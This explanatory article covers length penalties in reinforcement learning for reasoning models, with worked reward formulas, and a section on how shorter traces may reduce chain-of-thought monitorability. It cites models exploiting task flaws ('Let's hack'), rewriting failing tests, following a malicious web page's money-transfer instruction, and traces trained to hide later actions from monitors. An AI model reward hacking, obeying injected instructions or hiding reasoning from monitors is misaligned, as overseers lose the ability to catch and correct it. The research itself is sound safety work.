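# Length penalties in reinforcement learning for reasoning models, and what they remove from the reasoning

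## What a length penalty is and why it is used

A length penalty is a term in a reasoning model's training reward that makes shorter responses score higher than longer ones. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate working, called the chain of thought or trace, before they give a final answer. A trace can run from a few lines to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Developers use length penalties because long traces cost money and take time to generate, and because some of the text in them adds nothing to the answer.

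Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking the term "reasoning model" literally. The term refers to a model that outputs step-by-step intermediate text, but such a model doesn't necessarily reason as a person does. This matters for length penalties because the intermediate text may not be the same as the computation that produces the answer.

### How developers train a reasoning model

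The Chinese company DeepSeek published a training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The model receives a question with a known answer, such as a competition mathematics problem, and writes several complete responses. Each response is a rollout. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question.
2. A program marks each rollout. A right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A separate mark covers format, such as placing the working inside the required tags.
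3. The training algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of the whole group. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. An update to the model makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely in future, and those with a negative advantage less likely.

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), calculates the advantage of rollout *i* in a group of *G* as:

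$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 12 of the 16 rollouts are correct and all 16 follow the format. The accuracy rewards then have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, which gives each correct rollout an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. A correct rollout of 50 tokens and a correct rollout of 2,000 tokens both earn a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.58, so the reward does not favour the shorter one. If all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, regardless of length.

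DeepSeek left the reasoning trace unconstrained because it hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The average response also grew steadily longer as the model began to check its work and explore alternative solutions, so at least some of the added length came with better answers.

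Responses can also grow longer with little or no benefit. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained models of up to a trillion parameters, found that responses kept getting longer even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt. It calls this "length inertia". Doubling the maximum response length from about 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made the average response nearly twice as long, with only a marginal gain in reward.

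*Ring-Zero* traces this growth to the way the update counts tokens. If every token carries equal weight, a 2,000-token response has 40 times the weight of a 50-token response with the same advantage. Response length stayed flat when each response's weight was divided by its length, so a reward that ignores length does not explain the growth by itself. Growth also depends on the starting point. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025), training with no length penalty shortened two small models' responses to harder mathematics problems by 11% to 35%, depending on the model and the problem set. Those models had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs and had not yet been through reinforcement learning themselves.

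### What a penalty changes: the "1+1" example

Arora and Zanette asked a model with 7 billion parameters "How much is 1+1?", before and after training it with a length penalty.

Before training, the response fills more than a page. The trace reaches 2 after a few sentences about apples, then goes on to add blocks, fingers, litres of water, books, toy cars, dollars and tally marks. It mentions binary and Boolean algebra but dismisses both as irrelevant, and it also mentions Python, the Peano axioms, Roman numerals and Euclid. After training, the trace is three sentences that identify the two numbers, add them and state the sum, followed by a short written answer. The answer is 2 both before and after training.

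If the reward depends only on correctness, both responses get the full reward. With the penalty, the reward for a correct answer shrinks as the response gets longer, so the short response gets more. If every rollout in the group is correct, the longest ones fall below the group's average reward and get a negative advantage. Training then makes those correct responses less likely.

The example makes the method look better than it is, because adding 1 and 1 doesn't require a page of working. The model that gave the short answer was trained with the strongest of the four penalties that Arora and Zanette tried. On MATH500, a set of harder problems, it scored 83.3%, compared with 93.3% for the original model. Weaker penalties lowered the score much less.

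Length penalties are used partly because they are convenient. Arora and Zanette changed only a couple of lines in a standard training program and needed 100 training steps on about 3,200 problems, which took around 20 hours. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes length penalties as a now common remedy for overlong reasoning, but reports that simply combining one with the correctness reward often lowers performance.

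### What long traces cost

Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to relate each new token to all the tokens before it. Arora and Zanette point out that the computation this requires grows with the square of the text's length. The memory that holds earlier tokens grows in proportion to the length. Longer text also means longer waits for users and higher carbon emissions, and a company that has to match a competitor's prices may end up running its model at a loss.

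Providers usually charge by the token, so longer outputs cost more. The *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison* lists the price of one drawing task at each reasoning setting of several OpenAI models. For GPT-6 Astra, the price rose from 9.55 cents at the lowest setting (1,906 output tokens) to 63.21 cents at the highest (12,638 tokens).

Settings like these, which let a user choose how much a model reasons, are now a standard part of model releases. Raschka notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family came in three sizes, each with five or six effort settings. The hosting provider T-Systems lists similar options for models from OpenAI, Mistral and Qwen. *Thinking effort*, Thinking Machines' guide to its Inkling model, describes effort as a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1 and cautions that a higher number does not guarantee a longer or more accurate response.

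An effort setting applies when someone uses the model, while a length penalty applies during training. Developers can also build effort settings without a penalty. For *Ring-Zero*, they sorted the training questions into three levels of difficulty, gave each level its own instruction, and cut off any response that ran past the level's limit. The results on AIME 2026 show how unevenly length pays off:

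| Effort setting | Average tokens per response | Accuracy on AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% |

The number of tokens removed is a poor guide to how much useful work is lost. Going from high to medium removes more than 12,000 tokens and lowers the score by 0.6 percentage points, while going from medium to low removes fewer than 6,000 tokens and lowers it by 22 points.

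### What can happen when a trace shrinks

A basic length penalty depends only on the number of tokens in a trace, not on their content. If two traces both reach the right answer, the shorter one earns a higher reward, whatever reasoning the model left out.

A length penalty removes repetition. Suppose a model has to split a restaurant bill of £84 between four friends. In the long trace, it divides 84 by 4 and gets 21, then checks the answer by halving the bill twice, adding up four 21s, and dividing 84 by 4 again. In the short trace, it divides once and stops. The answer is the same, and a reader can still follow how the model got it.

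A length penalty can remove steps that the model needs to get the right answer. For example, an £80 coat is reduced by 25%, with a further 10% off at the till. In a long trace, the model takes 25% off £80 to get £60, then 10% off £60 to get the correct price of £54. In a short trace, it skips the intermediate price, adds the two percentages together and takes 35% off £80, which gives the wrong price of £52.

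A model may still work through intermediate steps that it doesn't write down. For example, if a shop orders 24 packets at 17p each, a long trace might multiply 17 by 20 to get 340, multiply 17 by 4 to get 68, and add them to reach 408p, or £4.08. A short trace might give only £4.08. The network may have computed the same two products internally, multiplied 17 by 25 and subtracted 17, or recalled the answer from its training data, and a reader cannot tell which from the text.

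One penalty can have all of these effects, on different questions or within a single trace. Repetition is also harder to tell from needed work than the restaurant bill suggests, because the value of a second calculation depends on whether the first was right. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) describes outcome efficiency, the share of a response's tokens spent reaching the correct answer for the first time. The measure is based on the observation that the first solution in a trace is correct in most cases, and that later solutions and checks add little accuracy. This supports cutting much of the checking, but not all of it, because the first solution is sometimes wrong.

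The mistake with the coat can show up in accuracy scores, but the difference between the restaurant bill and the packets can't, because the answer stays right in both. That difference matters a great deal to anyone who relies on the trace to find out what the model is doing, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants the answer.

### Why overseers read traces

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) sets out the case for reading traces. When training rewards only the final answer, nobody directly grades the wording of the trace, so it can contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Models that exploit a flaw in a task have written "Let's hack" in their traces. A model deceived by a malicious web page wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". An automated monitor that reads the trace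 can flag such cases for blocking or human review. Researchers also read traces to find faulty tests and to see when a model has recognised that it is being tested.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a model's reasoning trace can work. On hard tasks, a transformer has to use the trace as working memory, because the network cannot carry out a long enough series of dependent steps between one token and the next. On easier tasks, the model often writes its reasoning down even though it doesn't need to. Monitoring that depends on this habit is less robust because training can change it. The earlier packets example is one of these easier tasks for any model that can multiply small numbers without written working.

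Discussions of oversight use two easily confused terms, faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. One common test is to plant a hint in the question and, when the model follows it, check whether the trace shows that it did. Monitorability is narrower and more practical. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines it as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model will cause harm.

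A reasoning trace can be monitorable without being a faithful record of the model's computation. If a coding model omits half of its calculations but writes down a plan to rewrite a test that its program keeps failing, a monitor can still detect the cheating from the trace. A faithful trace can also be unmonitorable, because monitorability depends on the reader as well as the text. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a faithful trace in French for a monitor that does not understand French.

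Monitorability is also easier to score than faithfulness. Guan and colleagues multiply the share of true cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.855, while random guessing scores 0.25. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also treats monitorability as a concrete alternative to faithfulness, and proposes tracking legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow the trace) and coverage (whether the relevant reasoning is in it). A length penalty might well improve legibility by removing repetition, but it reduces coverage if it leads the model to do some of its reasoning without writing it down.

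### Warnings about length penalties

Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile and list length penalties among the things that could damage it. They warn, without testing it, that a penalty might cause a model to "shortcut important reasoning steps". They expect monitoring to remain useful on tasks too hard to complete without written reasoning, even if models become less inclined to write their reasoning down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar view in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), and expects the threat to come from commercial as well as technical pressures. Length penalties involve both, since they are a change in training that developers make largely to save money.

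Guan and colleagues also list length penalties among the reasons monitorability may decline. Ordinary language could be more compact, so a reward for brevity gives the model an incentive to compress it. They argue that, in principle, a penalty should also teach a model to leave out any information it does not need to reach its final answer. That could include sentences a monitor looks for. For example, a model may be able to complete a money transfer without noting that the instruction came from a web page.

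During the training of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, monitorability rose at first and then stayed largely steady, apart from a notable dip midway through training for Codex Max. Neither run isolated the effect of a length penalty, but monitorability tended to rise and fall with the length of the traces, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor across the study. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for writing traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability dropped sharply, and most of the drop appeared to come from the traces becoming drastically shorter.

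## Writing the reward

The penalty formula partly determines how much a trace shrinks and on which questions. Most formulas depend only on whether a rollout's final answer is right and how many tokens the rollout contains. In the formulas below, $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L$ is the length in tokens.

For example, a model might generate a group of four rollouts for one question. Three reach the right answer, in 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the fourth stops after 500 tokens with a wrong answer. A reward for correctness alone scores them 1, 1, 1 and 0. Each length penalty changes those scores differently.

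### A fixed price per token

The simplest penalty takes the same amount off the reward for every token. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, write it as:

$$R = c - \lambda L$$

Here λ is the penalty per token. At λ = 0.0001, every 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.1, and the four rollouts score 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and −0.05. The shortest right answer scores highest and the wrong answer lowest.

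That order holds only while λ is small. Su and Cardie began training at λ = 0.001, where 1,000 tokens cost as much as a right answer earns. The scores become 0, −1, −2 and −0.5, so the wrong rollout beats two of the right ones. To avoid relying on a single value, they adjust λ after each training step *t*:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_t + \eta\,(\text{acc}_t - \text{acc}_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

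The weight on the length penalty rises while the model's accuracy, $\text{acc}_t$, is above a reference level, and falls when accuracy drops below it. The reference level was 0.62, the original model's accuracy on the first batch of training questions. The constant η controls how quickly the weight changes.

A fixed penalty per token suits a developer who pays the same for every token and can watch accuracy closely during training. The total penalty is largest on hard questions, because those have the longest traces.

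### Comparing right answers with each other

Arora and Zanette compare each right answer with the other right answers to the same question:

$$R = c\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \text{mean}}{\text{sd}}\right)\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation (sd) are computed over only the correct rollouts for that question. The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 for a rollout of average length. The strength α is at least 0 and below 1, and limits how much reward a correct answer can lose. A wrong answer always scores 0, so a correct answer of any length scores higher.

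For the four rollouts, with α = 0.2, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The right rollouts have a mean length of 2,000 tokens and a standard deviation of about 816.
2. Their distances from the mean, in standard deviations, are −1.22, 0 and 1.22.
3. The sigmoid turns these into 0.227, 0.5 and 0.773.
4. The rewards are therefore about 0.955, 0.900 and 0.845. The wrong rollout gets 0.

Arora and Zanette then calculate a leave-one-out advantage, which is a rollout's reward minus the average reward of the others in the group:

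$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

The other three rollouts have an average reward of 0.582, so the 1,000-token rollout has an advantage of about 0.37. The other two correct rollouts have advantages of 0.30 and 0.23, and the wrong one has −0.90. Without a penalty, each correct rollout would have an advantage of 0.33 and the wrong one −1. Training with the penalty still makes all three correct answers more likely, but it favours the short one.

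The advantages change when every rollout in the group is correct. If the fourth rollout had reached the right answer in 2,000 tokens, the advantages would be about 0.08 for the 1,000-token rollout, 0 for the two of average length and −0.08 for the 3,000-token one.

The training algorithm affects how strongly training discourages the longest answer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is tiny when every answer is right, so the same two rollouts would get +1.41 and −1.41. They would get the same values at α = 0.02, because the division cancels α out. On questions the model always gets right, a developer using GRPO therefore has much less control over the penalty than the formula suggests.

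If the reward only compares a right answer's length with the median, long right answers fall below the group's average reward at a lower success rate. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes a reward of 1 for right answers up to the median length of the right answers, 0.5 for longer ones, and 0 for wrong ones. If a share *p* of the group is right, and half of those answers are short, the average reward is 0.75*p*. A long right answer falls below that average once *p* passes two thirds, or at least 11 of 16 rollouts. Under Arora and Zanette's formula with α = 0.2, a rollout as relatively long as the 3,000-token one falls below average only when about 94% of the group is right (assuming lengths spread evenly around the mean), which in a group of 16 means all of them. Vollmer's remedy is to raise a right answer's advantage to zero if it is negative.

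A relative penalty needs no target length, so it suits training questions of mixed difficulty. But the average length falls as the model's answers get shorter, and some answers are always longer than average, so the penalty continues to favor shorter answers however short they already are.

### Cutting off at a limit

Plain truncation gives a right answer its full reward up to a limit and nothing beyond it:

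$$R = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } L \le L_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{if } L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

With a limit of 2,500 tokens, the four rollouts compare with the relative penalty like this:

| Rollout | Relative penalty: reward | Relative penalty: advantage | Truncation: reward | Truncation: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.955 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 0.900 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.67 |
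| Right, 3,000 tokens | 0.845 | 0.23 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.67 |

The relative penalty gives the correct 3,000-token rollout slightly less reward than a shorter correct one, while truncation gives it the same reward as the wrong answer, so training makes both the long rollout and the wrong answer less likely. But truncation gives correct answers of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens the same reward, so a model can check its work without losing reward if it stays within the limit.

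Truncation also leaves the model with nothing to learn from many groups of rollouts. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that early in training, all 16 rollouts scored zero on nearly half of the questions, mainly because every one ran past the limit. They argue that truncation's poor results come from the training algorithm rather than the simplicity of the penalty. When they improved the algorithm, more elaborate penalties only fine-tuned the balance between accuracy and length. They also tried a tighter limit on questions that the model could already answer reliably.

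Some developers avoid a sharp cutoff at the token budget. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) multiplies the accuracy reward by a factor that falls gradually across a band around the budget. With a budget of 2,500 tokens and a 20% margin, the band would run from 2,000 to 3,000 tokens.

Truncation makes sense when the limit is real, such as a maximum output length on a phone, but it is a poor choice if many of the model's correct answers are much longer than the limit when training starts.

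### Charging more on easy questions

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, introduced the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), which sets the price of a token according to how often the model solves the question:

$$R = c - \beta L \max\left(p,\ \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

Here *p* is the fraction of the *G* rollouts that are correct, and β is the overall strength of the penalty. The term 1/*G* keeps a small penalty on questions that no rollout solves.

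Three of the four example rollouts are correct, so *p* is 0.75. With β = 0.0001, the penalty is 0.075 per 1,000 tokens, and the scores are 0.925, 0.850, 0.775 and −0.038. The penalty per 1,000 tokens would be 0.1 if all four rollouts were correct and 0.025 if only one were.

Xiang and colleagues used a far smaller β, 0.0000001. Their paper uses *N* for both the trace length and a normalising constant, so it is unclear whether this β applies to raw tokens. If it does, a 16,000-token trace loses at most 0.0016, which is negligible next to the reward for a right answer.

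The penalty still has an effect because GRPO enlarges small differences in reward. When all the rollouts for a question are right, their rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO scales up those differences by dividing by their standard deviation. The same thing happens when all the rollouts are wrong, so the shortest wrong answer gets the highest advantage. The hardest questions can therefore come under as much pressure to be short as the easiest, which is the opposite of what ALP intends. A developer can prevent this by leaving out groups with no right answers, or by using an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation.

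The trained model did adjust its length to difficulty, using 5.35 times as many tokens on hard questions as on easy ones, up from 2.41 times before training. However, a published model that Arora and Zanette had trained with their relative penalty reached 4.57, even though that penalty's formula contains no measure of difficulty. The two models had different starting points, so the figures do not show how much of the gap comes from the penalties.

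*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) goes a step further and sometimes pays for length:

$$R = c + d\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

The sign *d* is −1 if short reasoning is more accurate than long reasoning on that question, +1 if long reasoning is more accurate, and 0 if they are equally accurate. A right answer still scores higher than a wrong one, but sometimes only slightly. When *d* is +1, a wrong answer that uses 90% of the maximum length scores 0.9, while a right answer that uses 10% scores 1.1.

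Penalties that depend on difficulty suit a model that will be given questions its developer cannot sort by difficulty in advance. They need a reasonably large group of rollouts for each question. With four rollouts, the solve rate can take only five values, so one lucky guess changes the penalty a lot.

### Letting the user set a budget

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to follow a token budget in the prompt. They call the method Length Controlled Policy Optimization (LCPO). During training, each question ends with an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens", with a number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The first version rewards the model for matching the number exactly:

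$$R = c - \alpha\,|L_{\text{target}} - L|$$

With their α of 0.0003 and a target of 2,000 tokens, the four rollouts score 0.70, 1.00, 0.70 and −0.45. The 1,000-token answer loses as much as the 3,000-token one because the penalty depends only on the distance from the target. The penalty can also outweigh correctness, since a right answer more than 3,333 tokens from the target scores below zero, which is lower than the score for a wrong answer of exactly the requested length.

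The second version treats the number as a maximum:

$$R = c \times \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(L_{\text{target}} - L) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. With the same α and target, the rollouts score 0.80, 0.50, 0.20 and 0. A right answer that uses the whole budget gets only half the reward, which encourages the model to finish early. A right answer slightly over budget still scores higher than a wrong one, but a right answer 1,667 tokens or more over budget scores 0.

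Aggarwal and Welleck trained the exact version for 700 steps, then trained it for 120 more to produce the maximum version. The exact version's average length was within about 3% of the request on mathematics, but the error was 20% to 40% on other kinds of question. An exact target is useful for comparing a model's performance at different lengths. For most other purposes a maximum makes more sense, because an exact target makes the model pad its answers to easy questions.

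NAVER Cloud used a similar method to train *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), with about 300 steps using the exact reward followed by about 100 using the maximum reward. It used five budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, instead of random ones.

DeepSeek (2026), in its report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, describes an effort level *b* from 1 to 100 instead of a number of tokens. The prompt states the level, and the reward for each response includes this term:

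$$r_{\text{len}} = -\min\left\{C_{\max},\ k(b)\,\frac{L}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b - b_{\min})/\tau}$$

Here *L* is the number of reasoning tokens, $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length, and $C_{\max}$ is the maximum penalty. The penalty per token, *k*(*b*), falls as the effort level rises. DeepSeek compares each response only with others at the same effort level, so a high-effort response is not disadvantaged for being longer than a low-effort one.

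DeepSeek explains the exponential with a short calculation. A model gets the best score if it keeps reasoning until the next token costs more than it adds to the chance of a right answer. Suppose that this benefit shrinks exponentially as the trace grows, at a rate set by a constant *s*. The best length is then:

$$L^*(b) = \text{constant} + \frac{s}{\tau}\,(b - b_{\min})$$

Equal steps in effort therefore add equal numbers of tokens. If *s* were 2,000 tokens and τ were 25, each extra 25 points of effort would add 2,000 tokens. DeepSeek presents this as an approximation, and it fails once a response reaches the maximum deduction, because further tokens no longer lower the reward. In tests on eight benchmarks, raising the effort from 25 to 100 made responses 2.0 to 3.1 times as long. Customers can choose low, high or max effort, which correspond to levels of 50, 75 and 100.

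Developers can also combine designs. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the effort setting controls a hard length limit, and a rollout that exceeds it stops and gets no reward for correctness. A per-token penalty then gives the shorter of two equally correct answers a higher reward.

A budget suits a service whose users want different things from the same model. But Xiang and colleagues point out that users often don't know how hard a question is before they ask it.

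### Making wrong answers longer

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, designed a reward that shortens right answers and lengthens wrong ones. It follows part of a cosine curve:

$$R = r_{\text{end}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{end}})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

The reward moves smoothly from $r_{\text{start}}$ at zero length to $r_{\text{end}}$ at the limit. (The formula in the paper's appendix swaps the two ends if read literally, so the version here follows the definitions in the main text.) In a typical setting, the reward for a right answer falls from 2 at zero length to 1 near the limit, while the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0. A response that hits the limit gets −10.

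With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the four rollouts score 1.85, 1.50, 1.15 and −9.62. If the wrong rollout had continued to 3,000 tokens and still been wrong, it would have scored −1.46. The model therefore gets a higher reward by reasoning for longer on questions it is likely to get wrong.

The size of that incentive depends on the model's probability *p* of being right. If the model answers almost immediately, its expected reward is 2*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 10. If it waits until just before the limit, its expected reward is *p*, even if the extra reasoning has not improved its chances. Answering early therefore gives a higher expected reward only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. Yeo and colleagues call this effect a kind of trained risk aversion.

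The reward also encourages padding. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. Yeo and colleagues added a second penalty for repeated text, typically 0.05 for each token in a 40-token run that had already appeared. This penalty depends on the words in the trace, but it detects only exact repetition, so a model can avoid it by checking the same sum in different words.

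Yeo and colleagues designed the cosine reward to keep response length stable while a model learned to reason, because training with a reward for correctness alone had made responses exceed the context window. The cosine reward is better suited to that purpose than to shortening the responses of a model that already reasons well.

### Choosing between the designs

Here are the scores for the same four rollouts under each design. The settings are the illustrative ones used above, so the order within each row matters more than the size of the scores.

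| Design | Right, 1,000 | Right, 2,000 | Right, 3,000 | Wrong, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed price, λ = 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| Relative penalty, α = 0.2 | 0.955 | 0.900 | 0.845 | 0 |
| Truncation at 2,500 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ALP, β = 0.0001 | 0.925 | 0.850 | 0.775 | −0.038 |
| Exact budget of 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.45 |
| Maximum budget of 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
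| Cosine, limit of 4,000 | 1.85 | 1.50 | 1.15 | −9.62 |

A developer has to decide whether to measure length against a fixed number or against other rollouts. A fixed number makes compute use predictable, but it has to suit both the model and the questions. A relative measure adapts to both automatically, but it has no built-in point at which it stops favoring shorter responses.

A fixed length usually works better as a ceiling than as a target. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares three designs. A reward for the shortest trace drove the reasoning length to zero. A two-sided reward cut it by 60% but greatly reduced accuracy. The developers settled on a one-sided penalty, which does not draw the model towards an artificial length.

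Another decision is whether to penalise wrong answers for their length. Doing so teaches the model to give up sooner on questions it can't solve, which saves tokens but also rewards quick guesses. Penalising length only in correct answers removes this incentive, and *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites evidence that it can make training more stable. *ERR+* (2026) takes a middle course, in which length can raise the reward for a right answer if it is short or lower it if it is long, but can only lower the reward for a wrong answer.

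It also matters which tokens the penalty counts. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* reports that penalizing only the tokens inside the marked reasoning block taught the model to close the block early without learning to reason more efficiently. The paper's final formula counts the whole response.

Despite these differences, every design in the table scores the whole trace by its token count, so a needed step counts the same as a repeated one of equal length.

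The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that suggests search queries, gives a practical example of why token count alone can't show whether a trace is the right length. A short trace may mean that the user's intention was obvious, or that the model ignored the input and guessed a popular query. A long trace may be redundant, or it may contain a connection between product categories that the model needed to make.

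### Penalising single steps

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, try to direct the penalty at the steps that contribute least. Their method, SWAP, works as follows:

1. A program divides the trace into steps of roughly equal length, ending each one at a line break.
2. After each step *k*, it calculates the probability that the model would now give the correct answer. The gain $g_k$ is the change in the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the tokens of the answer.
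3. It compares the length of the trace with a target, which is the median length of the right answers in the group. A trace above the target receives a total penalty *P*:

$$P = \lambda\,\frac{L - L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}$$

4. It divides *P* among the steps, with larger shares for smaller gains. The share of step *k* is proportional to $e^{-g_k/\tau}$, where τ controls how sharply the shares differ.

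In the example group, the target is 2,000 tokens, so only the 3,000-token answer is over it. With λ = 1, that answer's total penalty is 0.5. Suppose the answer has three steps, the first with a gain of 1 and the others with no gain. With τ = 1, the first step gets a penalty of about 0.08 and the other two get about 0.21 each.

Each step also earns a reward if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above its previous peak. These step rewards and penalties affect training only when the final answer is correct. A separate reward for the final answer applies to every rollout.

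SWAP only partly protects useful steps. It gives each token the combined score of its own step and all later ones, so a useful early step can lose credit because of the padding that follows it. The method also needs a known correct answer and an extra calculation after every step, so it takes more work to run than a token count. It suits developers who have questions with checkable answers and want to limit the damage from a general cut in length.

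The measure of usefulness can also undervalue checking. If a model is already confident in the correct answer, checking it adds little or no gain, so the check takes a large share of the penalty, even though the same habit might catch a mistake on another question. SWAP would also treat a sentence that matters only to an overseer as padding if it doesn't make the correct answer more likely.

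## Setting the strength of the penalty and avoiding collapse

With GRPO, a length penalty's coefficient, such as Arora and Zanette's α, often doesn't control how hard training pushes for shorter answers, although that is its purpose. A coefficient that looks negligible can shorten traces as quickly as one a hundred times larger. In some runs, length and accuracy both fall and never recover, which researchers call collapse.

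### Why a small coefficient can have a large effect

Arora and Zanette use a calculation to explain the problem. They assume that every rollout for a question is right and that the penalty spreads the rewards evenly from 1 − α for the longest answer to 1 for the shortest.

1. The mean reward is halfway between the two, at 1 − α/2.
2. The standard deviation of an even spread is its width divided by √12, which here is α/√12.
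3. For the shortest answer, GRPO's advantage is therefore:

$$A = \frac{1 - (1 - \alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

The α cancels out, so the shortest answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the longest gets −1.73 whether α is 0.4 or 0.004. Without a penalty, a right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 when only a quarter of its group is right. Training therefore reinforces the shortest answer to an easy question as strongly as a right answer to a hard one.

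The even spread simplifies the arithmetic, but the result doesn't depend on it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEAD* that when every answer in a group is correct, each reward is a constant plus the coefficient times a length term. Subtracting the mean removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the coefficient.

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, keep one more detail in the formula, a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. With a penalty of β per token, the advantage in an all-right group is:

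$$A_i = \frac{-\beta\,(L_i - \mu_L)}{\beta\,\sigma_L + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu_L$ and $\sigma_L$ are the mean and standard deviation of the penalised lengths. β cancels only if $\beta\sigma_L$ is much larger than ε. If ε is 0.0001, β is 0.0002 and the standard deviation is 500 tokens, then $\beta\sigma_L$ is 0.1 and ε makes almost no difference. With the same ε, a β of 0.0000001 and a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, $\beta\sigma_L$ equals ε, so every advantage is halved.

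The coefficient still matters in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. In the four-rollout example from the previous section, the right answers have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and the wrong one has 500. Under Arora and Zanette's reward with GRPO's normalisation, the shortest right answer's advantage exceeds the longest one's by 0.28 at α = 0.2 and by 0.03 at α = 0.02. In the all-right version of this group, the gap is 2.83 at both settings.

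The effective strength of the penalty depends on how many groups contain only correct answers, and that number rises as the model improves. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time gets all 16 rollouts right in about 19% of groups, and one that is right 99% of the time does so in about 85%. In the *DLER* experiments, Liu and colleagues found that these groups grew to nearly 40% of the batch (the set of questions used for one update). An initially mild penalty can therefore become severe even if its coefficient stays the same.

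When Arora and Zanette trained with normalised advantages, response length fell rapidly and accuracy fell sharply. They think the cut in length was too large for the model to adapt to.

A length penalty can also give a long correct answer a negative advantage, as the previous section explained. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), the penalty lowers such an answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17.

### Eleven rewards under the same conditions

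In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee and colleagues compared 11 reward configurations on the reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B. Each run used GRPO with groups of 16 and lasted 1,200 steps, on about 15,000 mathematics problems. Reasoning was limited to 8,192 tokens during training.

In their main comparison, they gave every right answer a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity and varied only β, the weight on the length of wrong answers. They ran the correct-only version (β = 0) from two random starting points. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and average tokens per response. The original model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

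| Step | β = 0, run 1 | β = 0, run 2 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
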